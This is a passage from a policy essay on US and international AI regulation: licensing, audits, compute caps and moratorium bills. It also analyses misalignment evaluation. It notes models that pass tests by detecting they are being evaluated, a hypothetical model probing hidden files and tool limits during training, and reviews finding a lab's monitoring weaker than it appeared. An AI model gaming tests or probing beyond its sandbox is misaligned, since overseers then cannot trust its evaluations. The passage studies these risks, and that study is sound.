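Anthropic's private lobbying was less ambitious. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, a House bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. He found it stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden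 so much state law. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the President's name for all AI), which President Trump published on 29 September, is entirely voluntary. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

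The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had finished anything.

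| Measure | Who tests | What triggers the duties | Who can block a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Much the same as SB 53 | Nobody | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | The Commission | In force |
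| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | 10²⁶ operations | Nobody, if the developer takes part | In committee |
| Anthropic's June proposal | The developer and independent evaluators | 10²⁵ operations, plus large AI revenue or research spending | The government, at release | Proposal |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Development of frontier models | A court, at the government's request | Draft under revision |
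| Amodei's November principles | The government or testers it licenses | Training or internal use of a frontier model | The government, including during training | Proposal |
| White House Accord | An internal team and a hired auditor | Signing the Accord | Nobody | Voluntary |

The table describes only the powers in each measure itself, but an administration can sometimes use other laws. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. That is a reason to write a procedure into law. Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

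Congress has not passed any of these bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs in September, but that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would not act on AI before the election. Other senators were negotiating a bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by the end of the month. Soon afterwards, a Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

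A public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic majority passes. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside his company.

### One model under a licence

If Congress turned the November principles into law, a company that wanted to train a model much more capable than its last one would first send the regulator a risk assessment. There would be no model to test yet, so the regulator could judge only the precautions. It might ask who could copy the weights, whether the training computers had internet access, and what software would monitor the model's behaviour. An embedded evaluator could then confirm that the company had switched that software on.

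Halfway through training, the model starts searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools, as OpenAI's agents did. The company reports this as a serious incident, and the regulator suspends the training run until the company can explain the behaviour. A law that covered only releases would have let the company decide whether to continue training.

The waiting period begins when training ends. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already observes 14 days voluntarily. During this period, licensed testers try to get the model to help an amateur make a biological weapon, to break into a well-defended computer network, and to deceive the people supervising it. AISI's test in July showed that the testers need to take precautions of their own.

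The regulator could then approve the model, refuse it, or attach conditions, such as allowing only invited customers to use its hacking abilities. If the regulator refuses, it gives reasons and the company can appeal. If a fault appears later, the regulator withdraws its permission and the company turns the model off. A company can't turn off an open-source model, so the regulator should ask for stronger evidence before approving one.

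Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the same company would face fewer obstacles. It would give the Department of Energy whatever the department requested and receive a report. It could then release the model even if the report was alarming. It might also decide that taking part was too slow and pay the fine instead. At the minimum rate, the fine for 90 days would be $90 million, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the bill sets no maximum, so a company could not count on paying so little.

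### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A licensing agency would have to decide whether to believe documents like Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), part of which argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report says the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, their known faults should cause little harm, and severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Even if such misalignment exists, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

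METR reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

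METR's review was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it. Anthropic therefore let its critics publish an unflattering judgement, which is a point in favour of outside evaluation.

For a licence, the reasons for judging a model safe matter more than the verdict. If a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the evidence for its safety stops applying as its successors become more capable. An agency could have approved Anthropic's July models on this evidence and still had no good basis for approving much stronger ones.

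A second set of reviews, in November, suggests how quickly this could happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator that relied on Anthropic's own judgment of whether they had crossed it might have missed the warning.

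A misleading test is also a problem for licensing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerously misaligned. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass the test and 45 fail by mistake. 80 of the misaligned models also pass, because they often detect that they are being tested and behave well. Of the 935 approved models, 8.6% are misaligned, compared with 10% before testing. If only 10 misaligned models could pass, the share would fall to 1.2%. AISI's results for the newer Claude models suggest that the danger is real.

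A weak test for misalignment may do harm if people trust it. A hospital might connect a licensed model to its patient records because a government agency had approved it. Tests for misuse are more reliable. If a model breaks into a realistic network in ten out of ten trials, evaluators know that criminals could use it, whatever its goals. The case for licensing is therefore stronger for misuse than for misalignment, at least until researchers find better ways to examine a model's goals.

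A legislature has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Two laws might use the same tests and testers but lead to opposite decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is safe, and nobody knows how to show this for a very capable model, the agency has to refuse the licence, and the licensing requirement amounts to a halt. MIRI would welcome that result. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, as in Anthropic's leaked bill, the agency has to allow the model when the evidence is inconclusive.

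Amodei's November plan leans towards putting the burden on the developer. According to Parekh, he would prefer to slow the industry by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safety and security. This rewards companies for improving their precautions, but it also requires someone to decide what counts as adequate. METR's October review suggests that nobody yet has good enough methods for judging whether precautions against misalignment are adequate.

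### Whether regulators have the means

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine whether the American government could run disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing schemes. They warn of "regulatory mismatch", when a rule does little about the harm it is meant to prevent.

Guha and colleagues use biological weapons to illustrate a limit of licensing. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and described how to make them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. If chatbots provide nothing beyond what an encyclopaedia does, licensing them will not prevent an attack, and controls on laboratories and raw materials might work better.

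That comparison used models that are now very old. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, which is far beyond what anyone could look up. The argument about mismatch is therefore much weaker for cyber attacks. But its method is still right, and a licensing agency should ask how much more harm people could do with a model than without it.

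Guha and colleagues also doubt that government is ready. An agency needs technical experts to check what companies tell it, and researchers don't agree on the standards it should apply. A standard for every use of a general-purpose model is especially hard to write, because the same model might draft a school timetable and control laboratory equipment. Guha and colleagues see auditing as effective but expensive. It is also unclear which part of government should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, while Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want a new federal department for AI.

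AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 is the best evidence that a government can find the skilled staff it needs, but the investigators lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fix this by letting the government demand the training data and details of the training method. Without that access, even a regulator with skilled staff would have to guess how a model was trained.

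### Licences and competition

The most familiar objection from people who blame profit is that large companies like licences because small rivals cannot get them. This is a form of regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly because each company has a lot at stake while each member of the public has very little.

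Licensing can keep new companies out of an industry, as it did with American airlines. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and an applicant had to show that the public needed its service. Existing airlines could object that a newcomer would take their passengers. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none.

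Airlines also needed safety certificates from the FAA, and still do. After Congress ended the board's control over entry, many new airlines started, and flying kept getting safer. The barrier had been the test of whether the market needed another airline, not the safety requirement. None of the AI proposals includes a test of market need.

Safety rules can still favour big companies if complying costs too much. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week, websites had reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The law did not require a licence, so even ordinary compliance can push customers towards the largest supplier.

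A $10 million evaluation would be trivial for Anthropic but would ruin a company with $20 million in revenue. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and Anthropic's June proposal avoid this problem by exempting small companies, which somewhat reduces safety. A charity or government laboratory could train a very dangerous model without earning anything. SB 53 would give it lighter duties than a company with the same model, and Anthropic's proposal would cover it only if it counted as a company and spent more than $1 billion on research. The technical diagnosis does not justify this exemption. It would be fairer to base the duties on the model's abilities and have the government pay for small developers' tests.

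David Sacks predicts that a "DMV for AI" would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and fears that America would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same rules (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also accuses Amodei of wanting to centralise a technology that he considers too powerful to centralise.

The queues for testing need not be long. If six developers each submitted five frontier models a year, and a team of testers needed four weeks for each model, one team could examine 13 models a year and three teams could handle all 30. The DMV, by contrast, deals with millions of drivers. Delays would grow if the law covered every minor update or if Congress failed to fund the testers, so there are good reasons to define the duties narrowly and pay for the testing properly.

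Kahn replies that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and a sandwich shop there has to follow more rules than OpenAI does at the federal level. The number of restaurants shows that rules don't always create monopolies, but restaurants are cheap to open. Large passenger jets are a closer comparison, and Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of them under the kind of regulation that Amodei recommends. The high cost of designing a jet probably explains most of that concentration. But training a frontier model is also very expensive, so a licence could add to concentration that already exists.

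Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than America on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules do little to delay the training of a powerful model, so they don't answer Sacks's objection. Amodei's answer is to combine regulation with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against theft. If those measures failed, slow licensing in America could leave a less cautious developer in the lead. This objection counts against licensing in one country, however honest the testers are, and it would apply equally if the developers were charities.

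Critics can also object to Amodei helping to design the rules, even if he means them to favour smaller competitors. In June he announced that Anthropic intended to give its policy proposals "substantial financial backing". That backing might matter because the leaked bill would have made a model much harder to block than his public essays imply. Anthropic may only have been trying to attract Republican votes, but legislators couldn't easily distinguish that motive from self-interest. The remedy is to publish such drafts and have the standards written by people the industry does not pay.

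Even a fair licensing system would not address much of what critics blame on the profit motive. A company whose obedient systems passed every test could still use them to dismiss workers, raise prices or gain political power, with the government's approval. Schneier and Sanders are right that screening models won't solve these problems, but it may still help against agents that break into other people's computers.

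### Auditors and the companies that pay them

An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason not to upset that client. The White House Accord does nothing to prevent this, since each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic's June proposal has the same weakness, although it calls for qualified evaluators and public reviews.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how serious the problem can be in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did.

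For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists changed the system by assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

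Gujarat is good evidence that the objection about payment is a reason to change how audits are done rather than to abandon them. A government could charge frontier developers a compulsory fee and use it to pay evaluators chosen by the regulator. American nuclear plants already fund most of their regulator's budget through fees, and they don't choose their inspectors. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Congress could apply these measures to the Accord's auditors without creating a licence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

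The FAA is a less reassuring example than Amodei suggests. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did such work said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. An AI regulator with too few experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because the people who understand a new model best work for the company that made it.

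Embedded evaluators would reduce that dependence. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners can see a great deal, but they may also come to share the bank's point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study its supervision, and he found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would barring them from joining the company soon afterwards.

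Access inside a company is also less useful to the public if the evaluator cannot publish what it finds. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it gave METR extensive private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence.

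Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a commercial reason, but someone worried about the race would also want to keep such information from competitors. A regulator could resolve the conflict by receiving the full version and deciding what the public may see. The regulator would also need protection from political pressure, because an evaluator independent of Anthropic could still depend on a President who wants a favourite company to win.

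Gujarat's auditors could measure what came out of a chimney, and a second inspector could repeat the measurement. Better pay and access cannot give AI evaluators that advantage. Even an honest evaluator with full access to a company might approve a misaligned model that behaved perfectly in every test. For that risk, a regulator would do better for now to base permission on precautions an inspector can see, such as live monitoring, secure test environments and limits on what a model can reach.

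## Limits on computing power and data centres

Limits on computing power appeal to supporters of the technical diagnosis because inspectors can count computer chips without understanding the model being trained on them or relying on tests that the model might recognise. Some people who blame profit also want limits, usually on the data centres that house the chips, because these use land, water and electricity that other people need.

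### Why computation is a point of control

AI improves through more computation, better methods and better data. Methods and data are easy to copy and hide, but large-scale computation needs thousands of specialised chips, a building and a power supply.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in favourable conditions. At that speed, 100,000 of them would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Sixteen chips would take about 200 years. Renting the 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $56 million. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations,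 and that the computation used to train the most intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

A few companies, including Nvidia, control the supply of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also points to TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and to ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody could copy the existing one quickly or in secret.

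Governments could regulate computing power in three ways. They could let developers train models of any size but impose extra duties above a threshold of computation, as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act do. They could cap the computation allowed in a training run. Or they could halt the building of data centres, which would stop companies from adding computing power but would not restrict how they use what they have. A company that already had 100,000 H100 chips could still perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, about thirty times SB 53's threshold.

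### A cap enforced by treaty

MIRI wants governments to be able to stop AI development worldwide, and Scher and his colleagues there have drafted an agreement that shows how. A similar draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), appeared two years earlier. The MIRI agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Many existing models exceed the cap, so it would also prohibit further training of them above 10²³ operations. Companies could keep running their existing models, and an international technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

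The cap is deliberately below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for limits below what countries already have, since it made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of warships.

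A company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would have to show its code and data to the technical body. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would check that the company was using only methods on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause.

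Governments would have to find the chips to prevent secret training runs. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the monitored sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which needs faster connections than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

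Almost every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in just six months, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

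Another weakness of the plan, which better inspections would not fix, is that the chips would still exist. A country that left the agreement with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a hundred times larger than the cap in 12 days. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that to a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

The draft is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research much just by being run. METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic makes that doubtful. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to restrict new models and also monitor what existing ones were doing, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive.

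A cap applies to charities and ministries as well as companies, which is a clear advantage over taxes and changes of ownership if the technical diagnosis is right. The cap would achieve less if AI systems reliably did what companies intended. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and concentrated power, and it would protect jobs that only future models could do. But the medical practice could replace four doctors if an existing model was good enough. The cap might even strengthen the companies that trained large models before it began, because no newcomer could legally train a rival.

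### How quickly a cap erodes

Better methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed cap gets weaker every year. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *C* operations to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If efficiency triples each year, for example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. By then it would be exempt from the EU duties that begin at 10²⁵, and just over a year later it would fit under MIRI's cap.

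| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Years until the model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 8.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 |

The usual figure of three comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites estimates close to three, including one based on the cost of running models rather than training them.

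Other recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year if later stages of training count too. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly factor of 16 to 60, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10, but individual results range from 2 to 400 and it calls the method "quite unreliable". Outsiders often don't know how much computation a company used, so they have few models to compare. If a legislature assumed that efficiency triples each year, its cap could easily be out of date in half the time it expected.

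A cap on training computation counts operations, so lower prices for using AI do not by themselves weaken it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and tenfold a year, but attributes only about a threefold improvement to better algorithms. The rest comes from competition and cheaper hardware. If a company halves its profit margin, its customers pay less, but training a similar model takes as many operations as before. A developer may even use extra computation to train a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

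A cap on computing power might also slow the improvements in algorithms that would make it less effective over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from using a few ideas in ever larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the gains would have been much smaller if computation had not grown. However, the experiments were tiny compared with a run of 10²⁴ operations, so they are weak evidence about how a cap at that level would work.

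Better data could weaken a cap even if training runs stopped growing. A small model can learn from a large model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. Strong models trained before the cap could still be used to train small ones. A cap would therefore probably be better at preventing models far beyond today's best than at preventing imitations of today's best that take little computation to train.

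Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to shrink the permitted clusters too. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to less than one chip after three years, and inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research, forbidding people to publish, teach or fund methods that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, while allowing research on specific applications. Scher and colleagues compare this with a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. It remains unsettled whether that law can constitutionally cover discoveries by private citizens.

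*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check compliance but leaves open which research to forbid. This is hard to decide because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also make a general one cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, though interviews will reveal less as AI agents do more of the work.

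### The Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a version in the House. The act does not cap training and is separate from Sanders's later bill to ban superintelligence.

The bill's findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. They also quote the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. They include predictions of mass job losses and describe a planned data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

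The bill's definition of an AI data centre covers connected sites under common control, so a company could not avoid it by splitting a project among neighbouring buildings. A site qualifies if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also qualifies if its peak power exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objects in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that many ordinary cloud data centres fit this description. AI made up about a quarter of data centres' work in 2025.

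Companies could not start or continue building such sites, or upgrade existing ones. The bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as upgrading. If replacing chips doesn't count, companies could add much more computing power inside the buildings they already have. The halt has no exception for governments, universities or charities.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and subsidies. The Secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to check this information. The reports would not cover how much computation a site used for training or which models it trained, so a regulator worried about loss of control could get little more from them than a rough estimate of computation based on energy use.

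### What would end the halt

Under the bill, the halt would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that eight conditions were met, and one of those laws would have to end the halt expressly. The government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity". There must also be policies that prevent job displacement and a way to share the companies' wealth with the public. The other five conditions apply to data centres built after the halt. These must not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, they must create union jobs, and local communities must be able to reject them.

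The bill's terms would not let Congress end the halt by meeting the economic conditions alone. Congress could still do so, because it can repeal an earlier Congress's law and because the bill names nobody to judge whether the new laws achieve what it requires. For example, Congress could lower electricity bills, declare the halt over and ignore the other conditions.

Measures on electricity are already moving ahead of the other limits. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reports that the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider whether data centres should pay for the power they use. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require data centres to have their own power sources, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

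Congress could meet all eight conditions and still leave much of the danger from loss of control in place, because the safety condition covers only products a company releases, not models it uses internally. After the halt, a company could build a solar-powered data centre with union labour and its neighbours' approval, then train an uncontrollable model there for its own staff to use.

If Congress passed Amodei's November proposals and the world adopted a verified cap on training, the danger of losing control of AI would fall sharply, but the bill's halt would continue until Congress also dealt with subsidies and union jobs. Purser calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks that tying so many problems to one solution makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. A better bill would tie the halt only to the safety condition and leave the electricity and labour rules to a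 separate law.

### The case for a halt

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors argue that Congress has fallen behind and needs time to catch up. Sanders says that a "handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of the economy, democracy and humanity. Ocasio-Cortez blames the absence of federal rules for existing harms, including sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. A halt would also change the companies' incentives, because they can currently gain by delaying regulation but under the bill would lose money for every month of delay.

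The halt could slow AI considerably. If computation for the largest models grows fivefold a year and training efficiency triples, the combined effect is equivalent to 15 times more computation each year. If the halt completely stopped the growth in computation, only the threefold efficiency gain would remain, and the total increase over three years would be 27-fold instead of 3,375-fold. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because companies could use more of their existing chips for training and run them for longer. Purser is right that the halt would not stop development, but it could still give researchers useful time.

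The bill has gained supporters since the summer, when Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, reported that a House committee was about to vote on data-centre energy bills but not on a moratorium. In November, after the midterm elections, Hawley also called for a moratorium. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. One of them, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine, cited energy costs, the strain on the grid and pollution. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a campaign letter for the bill, similarly cites electricity bills, water and the climate.

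Supporters with those priorities might leave the coalition once their bills stopped rising. A reader of Purser's article was more hopeful. The reader argued that the proposed law introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the larger risks of AI, and that they may listen because it also addresses their own concerns.

A sudden halt would also have economic costs. In December an interviewer suggested to Sanders that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession. *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) reports his reply that the companies should have thought of that before investing so much in a technology they call dangerous. That may be fair to the investors, but a recession would also hurt the workers he wants to protect.

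Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's diagnosis but reject this remedy. They accept that data centres take land, push up energy prices and create few jobs. But they object that a fight over buildings leaves the companies' power intact, and that the companies can withstand losing many of those fights. When officials in Saline township, Michigan, voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders also suspect that demand for data centres may fall as people run smaller models on their own devices. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) also argues that moratoria are no substitute for democratic control of AI.

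The Saline case supports a national law, because developers could not pressure Congress with a lawsuit as easily as they pressured a small town. A stronger objection to a halt is that it would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft more power. Data centres would become scarcer, so these companies could charge new AI companies more to rent their computers. A halt would also stop a public body from building a data centre for the publicly controlled AI that Schneier and Sanders want. They would rather tax AI computation, which would leave public developers free to build.

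### Building abroad

Purser's main practical worry is that companies would build elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and construction continued elsewhere in the region. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser also cites a forecast that capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 in five years. If American projects moved to such places, the United States would have less control over them, and environmental rules might be weaker. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* claims more broadly that a moratorium would ensure that another country won the race.

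The bill addresses this with an export ban, which would take effect the day the bill became law. It would cover chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training or use of AI, and would apply to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American halt. The sponsors say this would stop a global race. Singapore had no such power over its neighbours, so its experience does not show that an American halt would fail in the same way. Malaysia could not easily replace American projects without American chips.

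The ban would treat allies and rivals alike, and a country would have to meet the economic conditions as well as the safety one. A government with excellent safety laws but no rule about union jobs might not qualify, and the United States would not qualify at first. Purser warns that long-lasting export controls also encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips, which would weaken the United States' strongest leverage for an international safety agreement. Requiring only comparable safety laws would make the condition easier to meet and more relevant to the danger.

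Even that would probably not persuade China to stop. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would give China a seat on the governing council, a veto and inspectors inside American data centres. The Act offers China only the chance to buy chips it is already learning to make.

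## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence

After his data-centre bill, Sanders wrote a bill with Representative Greg Casar to restrict AI models themselves. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that outperforms people at most mental work. It would also pause development of the most advanced models until a new government department could regulate them.

The two sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described its purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The phrase mixes the two diagnoses by blaming rich owners for a technical problem, but the bill deals almost entirely with the technical problem.

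Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Congress has not passed it, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill gained momentum after the midterm elections, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

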